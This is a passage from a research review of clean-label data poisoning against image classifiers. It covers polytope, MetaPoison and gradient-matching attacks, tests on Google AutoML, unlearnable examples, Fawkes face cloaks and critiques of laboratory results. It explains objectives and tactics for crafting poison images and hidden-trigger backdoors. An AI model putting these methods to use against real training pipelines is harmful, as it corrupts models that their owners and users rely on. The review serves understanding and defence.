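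With many features, the poison images become the corners of a solid shape called a convex polytope, and the attacker wants the target inside it. A point is inside if it is a weighted average of the corners, with no negative weights and a total weight of 1. Zhu and colleagues prove that if the target is inside, every last layer that gives all the poison images their own label must also give the target that label, and that if the target is outside, some last layer can separate them. A target inside the shape gets the label because the last layer assigns each class a region with flat sides and no dents, so anything between points of the region is also in the region.

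The attacker does not know the victim's features, so he uses several surrogates and tries to surround the target in all of them. With five poison images x₁ to x₅, he minimises the sum, over the surrogates, of

‖f(t) − (c₁f(x₁) + … + c₅f(x₅))‖² / ‖f(t)‖²

where each c is at least 0 and the five add up to 1. The fraction is zero when the target lies inside the shape. Dividing by the size of the target's features stops any one surrogate from dominating the sum. The weights c can differ from one surrogate to the next, since the target can be anywhere inside.

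The polytope method places a looser requirement on each picture than the collision method does, which also makes the poison less conspicuous. When the researchers altered photographs of hooks to make a network mistake a fish for a hook, the collision method left a visible fish tail in one photograph and nearly a whole fish in another. The polytope method left no obvious pattern.

For the main experiment, Zhu and colleagues used 18 surrogates of six designs and randomly switched off some of their neurons at each step, so that the poison had to work on many slightly different networks. The victim had a network trained on 48,000 CIFAR-10 pictures and retrained its last layer on another 500. Five of these 500 were pictures of ships, poisoned to make the network misclassify a particular frog as a ship. The researchers repeated this for 50 frogs and eight network designs, two of which were not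 among the surrogates. In most cases the attack worked about half the time or more, while feature collision never worked more than half the time.

The paper summarises this as success rates of over 50% with 1% of the training set poisoned. That 1% is five of 500 pictures, so the victim has very little clean data to counteract the poison. The researchers also chose her training settings so that the network fitted all 500 pictures. The proof depends on this, because it only covers networks that classify the poison images as labelled. However, the method could still work when the attacker's surrogates and the victim's network had learned from entirely different pictures, 24,000 each.

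When the victim retrained the whole network, the success rate fell to almost zero. Surrounding the target in the features of several layers at once raised the rate back to over 60% for network designs that were among the attacker's surrogates. GoogLeNet, which differs more from those surrogates, remained very hard to poison.

### Two problems, one inside the other

Feature collision and the polytope attack both start from a guess about what will mislead the retrained network. The attacker could instead ask directly which poison images would leave the trained network with the error he wants. In symbols, he has two problems to solve:

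attacker: choose the poison images P that minimise L_adv(target, attacker's label; θ\*(P))

victim: θ\*(P) = the weights θ that minimise L_train(clean images and P, correct labels; θ)

L_train is the ordinary training loss. L_adv, the attacker's loss, is low when the network gives the target the label the attacker wants. L_adv is hard to minimize because it depends on weights that do not exist until the victim has trained on the attacker's images, and every change to a pixel changes those weights.

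An attacker can calculate how changing his images would change a trained support vector machine. For a CNN, the only sure way to find the victim's weights is to train the network, and he would have to retrain it for every small change to his images.

An attacker can use calculus to find how the trained weights would respond to a small change in the poison, without retraining the network. But this method needs a table that records, for every pair of weights, how a change in one affects the gradient of the other. Muñoz-González, Biggio and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, explain that the memory grows with the square of the number of weights and the computing time with the cube. Their test network, a CNN for handwritten digits, had more than 450,000 weights, so the table would have over 200 billion entries and take up about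 800 gigabytes. The attacker would need a new table after each change to the poison. The method also assumes that training has reached an exact minimum, but people normally stop training a deep network well before that.

Muñoz-González and colleagues therefore stopped the training after a limited number of steps and traced it backwards, working out how each step had depended on the poison. This made the calculation practical. They put 10 poison images with false labels among 1,000 digits to raise a CNN's overall error, but it rose only slightly. The same attack on a much simpler classifier raised the error from 2% to 4.3%. They concluded that deep networks seemed more resilient, at least in this simple case and with so little poison.

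### Looking two steps ahead

Huang and colleagues found that the attacker does not need to follow the training for long. MetaPoison, their method, takes a partly trained surrogate with weights θ₀ and simulates just two steps of the victim's training on data that includes the poison:

θ₁ = θ₀ − α × (gradient of the training loss at θ₀)

θ₂ = θ₁ − α × (gradient of the training loss at θ₁)

It then measures the attacker's loss at θ₂ and calculates how changing each pixel of the poison images would affect that loss. To get the new poison, it adjusts the pixels slightly in the direction that reduces this loss. The number α is the training step size.

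In a simplified case, a network has a single weight, which starts at 0, and the attacker has one poison image with one adjustable value, x. Training on this image pulls the weight towards x, with a gradient of (weight − x) and a step size of 0.1. The weight is 0.1x after one step and 0.19x after two. If the attacker wants the weight to be 1, setting x to 1 brings it to 0.19, and raising x to 2 brings it closer, to 0.38. With a full network, the computer adjusts thousands of pixels in the same way, tracing the effect of each pixel on all the weights through both steps.

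A full training run takes many thousands of steps, but Huang and colleagues give two reasons why simulating two is enough. First, earlier mathematical work suggests that the first few steps capture most of the effect, while rounding errors build up as the calculation gets longer. Second, a long simulation would tailor the poison to one particular run. The victim's network will start from different random weights and see the images in a different order, so the attacker wants poison that works on average over many runs.

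For the same reason, MetaPoison uses 24 surrogates at different stages of training. The first has gone through the data once, the second twice, and so on. For each change to the poison, the attack simulates two training steps on every surrogate and averages the attacker's loss. Each surrogate then trains on clean data for one more pass, and any that has finished training is reset to new random weights. The poison therefore has to push the network towards the attacker's goal at any point in its training. Poison made on only one surrogate did not mislead newly initialised networks.

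Huang and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning experiment from *Poison Frogs*, in which all the layers of a CIFAR-10 network can change. MetaPoison succeeded every time with about 25 poison images among 50,000, a budget of 0.05%, and needed no overlay. The attacker in this test, however, knew the victim's exact starting weights. In one successful attack, retraining moved the target across the decision boundary even though the poison images did not collide with the target in feature space, or even lie among pictures of the target's class.

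### Poison that works from scratch

The main advance in *MetaPoison* was in attacking networks that the victim trains from scratch. The researchers altered images of dogs to make the network misclassify a bird, and images of frogs to make it misclassify an aeroplane. The perturbation bound was 8, and the method could also shift the colours slightly, which it had not done in the fine-tuning test. For each pair of classes, the researchers attacked 10 targets and trained six networks per target.

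At a poison budget of 1%, the attack succeeded between 40% and 90% of the time, depending on the classes and the design of the network. It made ResNet20, a 20-layer CNN, misclassify birds as dogs 72% of the time. The poison had almost no effect on accuracy on ordinary images. The success rate fell most steeply between budgets of 1% and 0.1%, but some attacks still worked with five poison images, and a single altered dog image was occasionally enough to make the attack work on ResNet20. A few of the successes at the smallest budgets may be ordinary mistakes, since networks trained without poison also sometimes mislabelled the target birds.

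A budget of 1% amounts to 500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures. All 500 were in the dog class, which has 5,000 training pictures, so one in ten dog pictures was a poison image.

In these tests the attacker's surrogates had the same design and training settings as the victim's network. Changing the victim's settings lowered the success rate somewhat, but the design mattered more. Poison made on ResNet20 worked over 70% of the time on two other designs, while poison made on one of those, VGG13, did much worse on ResNet20. An attacker who can't see the victim's network would do best to prepare his images on the strongest surrogate he has. Huang and colleagues did this when they tried their poison on Google's commercial service, where it succeeded less often.

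Because MetaPoison works directly on the attacker's loss, an attacker can change his goal by changing the loss. In one variant, he alters pictures of the same class as the target so that the network no longer recognises the target, as somebody might do with photographs of himself before sending them to a face recognition company. At a budget of 10%, 20 networks misclassified the target bird every time and the target aeroplane 95% of the time. In another variant, he spreads a 10% budget evenly over all ten classes and tries to give a bird any label he chooses, which worked in 40% to 50% of cases. This variant would help with a collection that has so many classes that no single class contains enough pictures for the attack.

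Preparing 500 poison images took about six hours on one GPU, the kind of processor normally used to train networks. That is a short time for CIFAR-10, but most of it goes into simulating training on 24 surrogates, which takes much longer with larger images and datasets.

### Imitating the pull of a false label

Geiping and colleagues use correctly labelled pictures to imitate the effect of a mislabelled one. If the attacker could write false labels, he would add the photograph of his bag to the training set with the label "safe", and the network would learn to classify it that way. He can't, but he has the photograph and can use a surrogate network to calculate the gradient it would produce with that label. He then alters correctly labelled pictures until their combined gradient points in the same direction. Training changes the weights only through gradients, so the weights of the victim's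 network move much as they would if the mislabelled photograph were in the training set.

The method, gradient matching, compares the two directions by the cosine of the angle between them. If g_t is the gradient of the target with the attacker's label and g_p is the sum of the gradients of the poison images with their correct labels, the attacker changes the pixels to minimise

B = 1 − (g_t · g_p) / (‖g_t‖ × ‖g_p‖)

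The dot in the numerator is the dot product, which multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. Dividing by the lengths of both gradients makes B depend only on their directions. B is 0 when the gradients point the same way, 1 when they are at right angles and 2 when they point in opposite directions. Geiping and colleagues match only the direction because the lengths vary too much during training for the attacker to match them throughout.

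Here is a single training step for a network with only two weights. Suppose the target's gradient is (3, 4) and the clean pictures together have the gradient (−0.4, 0.1). Their dot product is

3 × (−0.4) + 4 × 0.1 = −0.8

Each training step moves the weights against the clean gradient, so the attacker's loss changes by about minus the step size times the dot product of the clean gradient and the gradient of the attacker's loss. Here the dot product is −0.8, so a step size of 0.1 raises the attacker's loss by about 0.08. Ordinary training therefore makes the network more certain of the correct answer for the target.

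Now the attacker adds poison images with the gradient (0.3, 0.3). It points almost exactly the same way as the target's gradient, with a cosine of 0.99, so B is only 0.01. The total gradient becomes (−0.1, 0.4), and the dot product is

3 × (−0.1) + 4 × 0.4 = +1.3

The same training step now lowers the attacker's loss by about 0.13. The victim's procedure has not changed, and the total gradient is no larger than before.

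Geiping and colleagues use a standard result about gradient descent to prove that the attacker's loss keeps falling if the steps are small enough and the total gradient keeps a positive dot product with the target's gradient throughout training. The argument is weakest at the dot-product condition, because the attacker matches the gradients at only one set of weights, those of his finished surrogate, while the victim's network starts from random weights and passes through thousands of other sets. No proof guarantees that the gradients will also match at those weights.

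In practice it carried over well enough. Geiping and colleagues measured the cosine while training two CIFAR-10 networks, one on clean data and one on poisoned data. The cosine was positive in both at first. It stayed positive in the poisoned network but later turned negative in the clean one, so that training worked against the attacker.

Gradient matching also needs much less computation than MetaPoison. It uses one surrogate instead of 24, simulates no training steps, and processes only the poison images rather than the whole collection. For popular collections, the attacker can download a trained network. Unlike feature collision, gradient matching accounts for the weights of every layer, which may be why it still works when the filters change.

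### Results on ImageNet

Because the attack needed relatively little computation, Geiping and colleagues could try it on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. They report that it was the first poisoning method to make modern networks misclassify a chosen image after training from scratch on the whole collection. With a poison budget of 0.05% and a perturbation bound of 8, the attack worked 80% of the time on ResNet-18, an 18-layer CNN. It also worked on larger networks such as ResNet-34 and ResNet-50 at a budget of 0.1%.

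The attack took less than four GPU hours. The researchers did not run MetaPoison, but they estimated from the number of calculations that it would have needed over 500 GPU days, or about 3,000 times as long.

The 80% probably means eight networks out of ten, because for ImageNet the team usually tested ten random cases and trained one network for each. With so few trials, the true rate could be anywhere from about 44% to 97%. The attacker also knew which network design the victim would use, and his surrogate had been trained on the clean version of the same image collection.

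The budget needs the same caution as for CIFAR-10, because all the poison images come from the class that the attacker wants the network to assign to the target. Huang and colleagues point out that with 1,000 classes of equal size, each class makes up 0.1% of the collection. A budget of 0.05% is therefore half of a class. In one case the target was an otter and the poison images were Labrador retrievers. At this budget, the attacker would have altered around 600 photographs, or about half of the Labradors in ImageNet.

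Geiping and colleagues also compared the methods on CIFAR-10 networks trained from scratch, with a budget of 1%. Bullseye in the table is a later version of the polytope attack.

| Method | Six-layer CNN, bound 32 | ResNet-18, bound 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching | 86.25% | 90.00% |
| Bullseye | 78.75% | 3.75% |
| Feature collision | 52.50% | 1.25% |
| MetaPoison | 35.00% (bound 16) | 42.50% |

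On the shallow network with a generous bound, feature collision works about half the time, so the complete failure that Huang and colleagues found does not extend to every network trained from scratch. On the deeper network it hardly works. MetaPoison does worse in her tests than in most of the tests in its own paper, where the victim did not by default use some of the standard techniques that she uses.

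These comparisons are not independent. Tom Goldstein of Maryland and W. Ronny Huang co-wrote *Poison Frogs*, the polytope paper, *MetaPoison* and *Witches' Brew*, so the same people developed the successive attacks and measured most of the progress. On a shared benchmark with a bound of 8, gradient matching again beat the older methods but succeeded less often than in the table.

### Crops and flips

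One of those standard techniques is data augmentation. Each time a picture comes up in training, the computer shifts it by a few pixels, crops it or flips it into its mirror image. People do this to make the network more accurate on new pictures, not to secure it. But poison depends on a precise pattern of small pixel changes, so a shift or a flip might spoil it.

Geiping and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 1% and a bound of 16. The attack succeeded every time when the victim trained without augmentation, but only 32.5% of the time when she used it. The attacker then applied random shifts, crops and flips to his own images at every step of preparing them, so that only patterns that survived these changes remained. This raised the success rate against augmentation to 91.25%.

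The attacker does not have to know which random shifts and flips the victim's computer will choose, but he does have to expect the right kind. The drop to 32.5% shows that experiments without augmentation can make an attack look much more dangerous than it would be against normal training. A defence can also seem stronger than it is if it has been tested only against attackers who did not expect it, as the recovery to 91.25% shows.

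### Vision transformers

Since 2020, many image classifiers have used vision transformers instead of convolutional networks. A vision transformer cuts a picture into square patches, turns each patch into a list of numbers, and learns which patches are relevant to each other so that it can repeatedly combine their information. Like a convolutional network, it learns by gradient descent, so gradient matching should work on it in principle.

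In *Vision Transformers Under Data Poisoning Attacks*, a bachelor's thesis at the University of Oregon, Peery (2023) tried the method on DeiT-Ti, a small vision transformer. Peery started from public weights and fine-tuned all of them. The recommended training for this network uses heavy augmentation, including Mixup, which blends two pictures and their labels, and Cutmix, which pastes part of one picture into another.

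The attack failed against this training. Peery had altered 50 of the 50,000 pictures in CIFAR-100, a 100-class relative of CIFAR-10, with a generous bound of 32. The same budget and bound worked in an easier test, where the victim's training continued from the same weights that the attacker had used. The network could therefore be poisoned, but the poison did not carry over to a new training run. With only light augmentation (crops and flips), gradient matching succeeded against all eight networks that Peery trained.

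Peery changed several other things between the two tests, so the result is weaker evidence for Mixup and Cutmix than it looks. The second test used CIFAR-10, ten times as many poison images, and much smaller pictures that the network cut into only four patches. All eight networks had the same target, a dog that the attacker wanted them to classify as a frog. Peery tried the attack under heavy augmentation only once, and it failed. Peery takes the failure as a sign that vision transformers are naturally more robust than CNNs, but the attack succeeded all eight times under light augmentation, which does not fit that view very well.

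Peery found in further experiments that Mixup and Cutmix were an effective defence, and recommends them where security matters. They may work because most poison images reach the network half-transparent or with a piece missing. An attacker might again adapt by blending his own pictures while preparing them. Peery's surrogate was trained with Mixup and Cutmix in the failed attempt, but this did not help the attack.

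The thesis also reports that the attack was stronger when it altered the pictures with the largest gradients, instead of picking pictures at random as gradient matching normally does. Peery had hoped to save computing time by altering only a few patches of each picture, but this reduced the success rate more than altering fewer pictures did. Peery often ran out of memory when the attack could alter every patch, even with DeiT-Ti, the tiny version of its design.

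## Poisoning tests on commercial cloud platforms

In most experiments on clean-label poisoning, the researchers trained the victim's network themselves, so they knew its design and could choose settings that suited the attack. An attacker whose victim uses a commercial cloud service has neither advantage. Tests on these services are therefore better evidence of the danger to customers. At least four papers from 2020 to 2023 report such tests. In two of them, Google's software trained image classifiers on poisoned pictures. The other two are about people who poison their own pictures to prevent others from exploiting the pictures.

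### Ten birds on Google's service

Customers of Google Cloud AutoML Vision supplied labelled images, set a limit on training time and chose a grade of model. The grade affected how fast the model made predictions. Google kept the network's design and the training procedure secret.

Huang and colleagues used the service to test dog pictures that they had altered, with the help of ResNet20, to make a classifier mistake a particular bird for a dog. They put these pictures into CIFAR-10 and uploaded the dataset. They chose the "mobile-high-accuracy-1" option and allowed one "node hour" (Google's unit of computing time) for training. Then they gave the trained model the unaltered photograph of the bird.

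The team targeted ten bird images and trained two models for each. With 250 poison images, which made up 0.5% of the dataset and 5% of its dog images, over 15% of the models classified the target bird as a dog. Accuracy on other images hardly changed. The team had no contact with Google's developers at the time.

Each of the 20 models counts for five percentage points, so "over 15%" should mean at least four successes. The exact 95% confidence interval for four successes out of 20 is about 6% to 44%. This interval is probably too narrow, because each pair of models shared a target. Some birds were easier to attack than others in the group's laboratory tests, and four successes could have come from only two birds.

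The same kind of poison had succeeded over 70% of the time on the group's own networks at a budget of 1%. On Google's service, judging by the published chart's scale, the success rate stayed below 30% even at budgets of up to about 10%. Google's software may have used a network design unlike any of the group's, started from weights that Google had already trained, or enlarged CIFAR-10's small images, which would smooth out the precise pixel changes that the poison depends on. Random crops and flips during training probably don't explain the drop by themselves, because in the laboratory they lowered the success rate on one network only from 95% to 76%.

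Huang and colleagues conclude that data poisoning is a credible threat to real-world systems. Their result shows that poison prepared on an attacker's own network can work on a model trained by a commercial platform, even if the attacker knows nothing about the platform's training process. But an attacker with one target and one attempt would usually have failed.

### One otter, five training runs

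Geiping and colleagues tried AutoML with ImageNet. AutoML accepted at most a million images, slightly fewer than ImageNet contains, so they uploaded up to 950 training pictures from each of the 1,000 classes. This left room for the 50,000 pictures they used to measure accuracy. Their surrogate was a ResNet-18 with public weights.

The researchers tried to make Google's AutoML model classify one photograph of an otter as a Labrador retriever. They used a poison budget of 0.1% and a perturbation bound of 32. Bounds of 8 and 16 had been enough to make their own ResNet-18 misclassify the same otter, but they report that the attack on AutoML required larger changes.

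All the poison images were again Labradors. At this budget they numbered about 950, as many as the class could hold, so nearly every Labrador image Google's software trained on was a poison image.

The team had the service train a model on this collection five times, for ten node hours each. All five models ranked "Labrador retriever" among the five most probable labels for the otter, and one ranked it first. The models classified 69% of ordinary pictures correctly.

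| | CIFAR-10 test | ImageNet test |
|---|---|---|
| Training pictures | 50,000 | just under 950,000 |
| Poison images | 250 | about 950 |
| Share of the poisoned class | 5% | practically all |
| Perturbation bound | 8, plus slight colour shifts | 32 |
| Target pictures | 10 | 1 |
| Models trained | 20 | 5 |
| Target got the attacker's label | over 15% | 1 of 5 |

Everywhere else in their paper, Geiping and colleagues count only first place as a success, and by that definition one of the five runs succeeded. The exact 95% confidence interval for that success rate is about 0.5% to 72%, so the true rate is very uncertain. The five runs also repeat one case, so they show how much the outcome varies when the software retrains on the same data but provide no information about other targets or classes.

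A top-five rank among 1,000 classes in all five runs is a stronger sign that the poison had some effect, but it is hard to say how strong. An otter looks somewhat like a brown dog, so a model trained on clean pictures might also rank a few dog breeds fairly high. None of the five runs used a clean collection for comparison.

### What the two AutoML tests left out

Both teams poisoned datasets in their own accounts. Their tests show how Google's software responded to poisoned images, but not whether an outsider could get such images into a customer's dataset. In the otter test, the outsider would have had to supply nearly all of the customer's Labrador images.

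Both teams also chose the same grade of model, which appears from its name to be a small network meant for phones. Google may have trained its larger models differently. A provider can replace the network behind a service at any time, so the results describe AutoML Vision as it was in 2020.

It seems safe to infer that these networks were CNNs, although Google did not disclose their design. In 2020, small image classifiers were nearly always convolutional, and vision transformers were only beginning to appear.

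An attacker who prepared poison on several network designs might have done better than either team, since both used only one. Geiping and colleagues compared the two approaches on a shared CIFAR-10 benchmark with a bound of 8. Poison made on four copies of ResNet-18 fooled a new ResNet-18 in 55% of trials and the fairly similar MobileNet-V2 in 37%, but VGG11, an older and simpler design, in only 7%. When they used six surrogates, two of each design, the rates were 49%, 38% and 35%. Mixed surrogates might not have worked on AutoML, whose design may have resembled none of the three, but an attacker who can't see the victim's network has good reason to use them. The published AutoML results don't include such an attempt.

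### Unlearnable pictures on Azure and PaddlePaddle

Owners of image collections sometimes want to stop other people from training models on their images. One approach is to alter the images so that a model trained on them does badly on unaltered ones. Researchers call the altered images unlearnable examples, a form of indiscriminate poisoning.

The owner can't control how an unauthorised user will label the pictures. Someone who takes pet photographs might sort them by breed or into a few broader groups. *Unlearnable Clusters* (2023) describes a method for this situation that uses clusters of pictures, ten in the main experiments, instead of the owner's labels. In one test, the unauthorised user relabels the pets into anywhere from 5 to 35 classes.

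The laboratory conditions were fairly demanding. The surrogate was a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, while the victim networks used three other architectures, started from random weights and were trained on randomly cropped and flipped images. The experiments covered six image datasets, including cars, flowers and food.

*Unlearnable Clusters* reports that the method also worked on two commercial platforms, Microsoft's Azure and Baidu's PaddlePaddle. This extends the evidence beyond Google, but for an attack with a much looser goal. The owner alters the whole collection and is satisfied with any loss of accuracy, whereas the attacker with the otter needed one particular wrong answer and otherwise normal behaviour. The drop in accuracy would expose a secret attack, but it doesn't matter to an owner who only wants the stolen pictures to be useless.

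### How a cloak hides a face

A customer of a face recognition service enrols people by uploading photographs labelled with their names, and the service then looks for those people in new photographs. It computes features with a network that the provider trained earlier. Some services train a last step on the enrolled pictures, while others store their features and compare new pictures with them.

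*Fawkes* (Shan, Wenger and colleagues, 2020) describes a program that lets ordinary people poison facial recognition systems. It is meant for use against companies like Clearview AI, which had collected more than three billion photographs from the web and built a system that recognises people without their consent. Before posting her photographs, a user runs them through the program, which adds small changes called a cloak. If a company later trains a model on these photographs, the model learns to associate her name with the wrong features.

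She has an advantage over attackers of AutoML customers because the company seeks out her pictures. Like them, she can't write false labels, because the company labels the pictures with her real name.

The program begins with another person whose features differ strongly from the user's, chosen from a public collection of faces. For each of her photographs x, it takes a random photograph t of this other person and looks for

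cloaked photograph = the picture x′ that minimises ‖f(x′) − f(t)‖, with D(x, x′) < 0.007

Here the features f come from a face recognition network. D measures how different two pictures look to a person and replaces the fixed limit on each pixel. Shan and colleagues found that a D of 0.007 is barely detectable in a full-size colour photograph. This resembles feature collision, but a cloak has to make the system misclassify every future photograph of the same person instead of one chosen picture.

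Suppose a system recognizes faces by a single feature. Alice's real face lies at 2, Bob's at 4 and Carl's at 13, and Alice's cloaks move all her posted photographs to 10. A security camera takes a new picture of Alice, which lies at 2. The nearest enrolled picture is Bob's, at a distance of 2, while Alice's own are at a distance of 8, so the system names Bob.

If Bob were not enrolled, the nearest pictures would be Alice's, because Carl's are at a distance of 11. Cloaks therefore work better when the system has many people enrolled. In one laboratory test, they protected the user in 68% of cases when the model covered two people and in over 99% when it covered more than six. Even without Bob, a system that reports a match only within a certain distance, say 3, would report no match.

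One uncloaked photograph at 2 would ruin the protection in this example, since every new picture of Alice would match it. The program's developers warn about this. In their tests, where the system trained a final step on the features, protection fell below 39% once more than 15% of the user's pictures were uncloaked.

Like other poison images, cloaks did not always work on networks other than the one used to prepare them. Shan and colleagues therefore prepared cloaks on networks first trained to ignore small changes to a picture. A change that still alters the features such a network extracts tends to affect other networks too. These "robust" cloaks protected users at least 95% of the time in laboratory tests on four networks.

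### Three face recognition services

The team then tried three services: Microsoft's Azure Face, Amazon Rekognition and Face++, a Chinese service that the payment company Alipay uses to check its customers' identities. They collected 82 photographs of one of the paper's authors in varied light and poses. They uploaded cloaked versions of 50 to each service, then tested whether it recognised the person in the other 32, unaltered photographs. The table shows the share of those 32 in which each service failed to recognise the person.

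| Service | No cloak | Normal cloak | Robust cloak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure Face | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Amazon Rekognition | 0% | 34% | 100% |
| Face++ | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The paper's summary reports 100% success against these services. In the team's tests, the robust cloaks achieved this on every service, but the normal cloaks did so only on Azure. The normal cloaks had no effect on Face++, so a service that is unaffected by one cloak can apparently still be fooled every time by another that looks just as harmless.

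The exact 95% confidence interval for 32 successes out of 32 is 89% to 100%. It applies to further photographs of the same author, taken under similar conditions. Because the test used only one face, it doesn't show how often cloaks would have protected other people. The description of the set-up also omits how many other faces the services had to choose from, which made a large difference in the laboratory.

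Amazon Rekognition compares a new photograph with the enrolled ones and reports a match if they are similar enough, so the Amazon test involved no training on the cloaked pictures. Azure required customers to call a "training" step before it would recognise anyone, so Shan and colleagues infer that Microsoft trained a model on the uploaded photographs. Azure is therefore the only one of the three services for which they give evidence of a poisoned model. On Amazon's service they poisoned the reference photographs, although the effect on the user is much the same.

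The researchers again uploaded the pictures themselves, but this matters less here than it does for AutoML, because a company that scrapes the web would collect cloaked pictures. It would also collect uncloaked photographs posted by friends, employers and newspapers, and the tests are unrealistic in leaving these out.

### Waiting for a better network

The team expected cloaks to improve along with face recognition. In *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021) reply that the company has an advantage because a user has to choose her cloak before she posts a picture. Once a company has copied the picture, she can't change the cloak, but the company can try every new network on it for years. Her face changes slowly, so the old pictures stay useful.

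The experiment used about 50,000 photographs of 530 celebrities. In each of 20 trials, one celebrity cloaked all the pictures that the company would collect. The system then had to recognise new, unaltered pictures of that celebrity by finding the most similar picture in its collection. The tools tested were the first public version of Fawkes, from July 2020, its April 2021 update, and LowKey, a similar tool from January 2021.

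The tools worked reasonably well against WebFace, an older network. The error rate was between 55% and 77% for people with cloaks, compared with 8% for people without. But the first version of Fawkes used WebFace to prepare its cloaks, and it did not substantially raise the error rate on any other network. People had therefore gained very little protection from the program's 500,000 downloads.

The update worked better than the earlier version. It made a second network, Celeb1M, fail every time and worked against several other established networks, but not against MagFace, which was published in March 2021, a month before the update. LowKey still worked against MagFace but not against CLIP, a general image model from OpenAI that the researchers had adapted to faces. With CLIP, the error rate for people who used LowKey was 16%.

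Users also couldn't repair the damage by switching to the newer version. When half of a person's pictures carried the old cloak and half the new one, Celeb1M's error rate was 6%, compared with 100% when all of them carried the new cloak. The pictures with the old cloak were close enough to the real face for the system to match them, much as it would match an uncloaked photograph.

To test whether small changes to pictures generally lose their effect over time, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues studied evasion on ImageNet instead of faces. They altered pictures so that a group of four networks from around 2015 never ranked the right label in their top five. Another network from 2015 did so for 36% of the same pictures, and a vision transformer from 2020 did so for 86%. The later networks did not have to be adapted to the attack, because they already differed from the original four and were usually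 better.

A company that doesn't want to wait can run the tools itself, because anyone can download or use them. The researchers cloaked pictures of 265 of the celebrities and trained WebFace further on both the clean and cloaked versions, each labelled with the right name. Afterwards it recognised other cloaked people as well as it recognised the average person. A second network, trained to detect cloaked pictures, found 99.8% of them with almost no false alarms. For someone hiding from the police, a cloak that is so easy to detect could be worse than none.

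Shan and colleagues had anticipated part of this, writing that they were under no illusion that the system was future-proof. When they gave the company a more heavily hardened network than the user's, protection dropped to 64%, and only more visible cloaks restored it to 100%.

The two papers' results are harder to reconcile for networks that already existed in 2020. The Fawkes paper reports protection of 95% or more across different networks, but Radiya-Dixit and colleagues found that the released program worked on only one. The difference may come partly from how the systems recognised people. The Fawkes laboratory tests mostly trained a last step on top of fixed features. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues found this method easier to poison than a search for the most similar picture, with error rates of at least 93% compared with 73% to 77%. But Rekognition also compares similarity, and the robust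 cloaks had worked on it every time. The released program may have been weaker than the version in the Fawkes paper.

The critics tested networks that anyone can download and did not repeat the commercial tests on Azure, Amazon or Face++. Azure may have become harder to fool since those tests. In 2021, the University of Chicago reported a "cat-and-mouse arms race" between the developers of Fawkes and Microsoft's service. Updates to Fawkes can protect the pictures that a user posts next, but not those that a company has already copied.

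Uncloaked pictures are the most serious problem for cloaks, because most people had photographs online before any of these tools existed. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues found that a single uncloaked picture could greatly reduce a user's protection. The Chicago team had proposed a second account under another name, with pictures altered to have the features of the user's real face. In their tests, this kept protection above 87% as long as less than 31% of the user's own pictures were uncloaked. *FoggySight* (2020), a scheme against face search, also relied on people poisoning pictures for one another. The critics answer that a company could use only pictures from before the first cloaking tools appeared, which later poisoning cannot change.

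This argument about time applies less to the attacks on AutoML. A cloak has to work on every network that anyone trains for as long as the user's face stays recognisable, but the attacker with the otter only needs one customer's model to be wrong while it is in use. Like the cloak's user, he has to prepare his pictures before the training, which he can't see. If the customer later retrains on the same pictures with a newer network, his poison may stop working.

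## The case that laboratory results overstate the danger

Sceptics would have expected the low success rates on Google's AutoML. They argue that poisoning attacks do well in the laboratory because researchers choose conditions that favour the attacks, which a real attacker can't do. Some of the best evidence for this comes from people who design such attacks. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) tested the published methods, including several that co-author Tom Goldstein had helped to develop, to "determine the extent to which we should fear them".

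### Old attacks under new conditions

The team examined four attacks. Feature collision and the polytope attack each target one unaltered picture, while the other two plant backdoors without false labels. In the clean-label backdoor, the attacker distorts a picture so that a network has trouble recognising it, then adds a small patch. The victim's network then has to rely on the patch to fit the label. The hidden-trigger backdoor keeps the patch out of the training set. The attacker alters pictures until their features match those of pictures with the patch, and uses the patch only on the finished model.

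Schwarzschild and colleagues first repeated each attack under conditions close to those in its original paper. They ran 100 trials per attack and chose the target and the pictures to poison at random each time. Then they changed one condition at a time. The table shows the success rates in per cent.

| Attack | Original conditions | Standard training | ResNet-18 as victim | Design unknown to the attacker |
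|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 92 | 51 | 4 | 4 |
| Polytope | 88 | 12 | 88 (no change made) | 16 |
| Clean-label backdoor | 86 | 1 | 80 | 86 (no change made) |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 69 | 11 | 18 | 2 |

"Standard training" here means that the victim rescales the pixel values, augments the pictures by randomly cropping and flipping them, and uses ordinary gradient descent with momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next. The original tests of feature collision and the polytope attack used Adam, a variant that adapts the step size for each weight. Schwarzschild and colleagues attribute some of the drop to the change from Adam. That fits the results for the polytope attack, which succeeded 37% of the time with Adam and 12% without it when the victim also rescaled and augmented the pictures. But feature collision did slightly better without Adam, at 51% compared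 with 42%.

The choice of network mattered even more for feature collision, whose success rate fell to 4% against a ResNet-18. The original experiments on CIFAR-10 used a small network that, trained as it was there, classifies only 74% of ordinary test images correctly. A ResNet-18 with standard training reaches 95%, so few people would have had reason to deploy the small network, on which the attack looked strongest.

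Some of the "clean-label" images were visibly altered. Feature collision made one cat unrecognisable, and the polytope attack covered an aeroplane in heavy noise, with a perturbation bound of 25.5, or a tenth of the brightness scale. When the researchers reduced the bound to 8, the success rate of feature collision fell from 92% to 7% and that of the clean-label backdoor fell from 86% to 10%, but the polytope attack still worked 80% of the time.

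Some tests favoured the attacker. The polytope attack's success rate rose to 100% when the victim took a network trained on CIFAR-100 and retrained its last layer on CIFAR-10, a more realistic kind of fine-tuning than the original test. The original researchers also do not seem to have picked easy classes, since feature collision succeeded less often on the frogs and aeroplanes of *Poison Frogs* (80%) than on random pairs of classes.

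Schwarzschild and colleagues also kept the poison budget at 1% while enlarging the dataset from 500 pictures to 50,000. The polytope attack's success rate fell from 100% to 26%, while the clean-label backdoor's rose from 6% to 92%. A budget of 1% is therefore a poor guide to an attack's chances unless the size of the dataset is also known.

### The same test for everyone

The group designed a benchmark to make attacks comparable. In its main test, the victim trains a network from scratch on CIFAR-10 with standard training. The attacker may alter 500 of the 50,000 pictures (1%), within a bound of 8, and prepares the poison on a trained ResNet-18. The victim's network is a ResNet-18, a MobileNetV2 or a VGG11. Each attack gets 100 trials on each design, and all attacks use the same list of randomly chosen targets.

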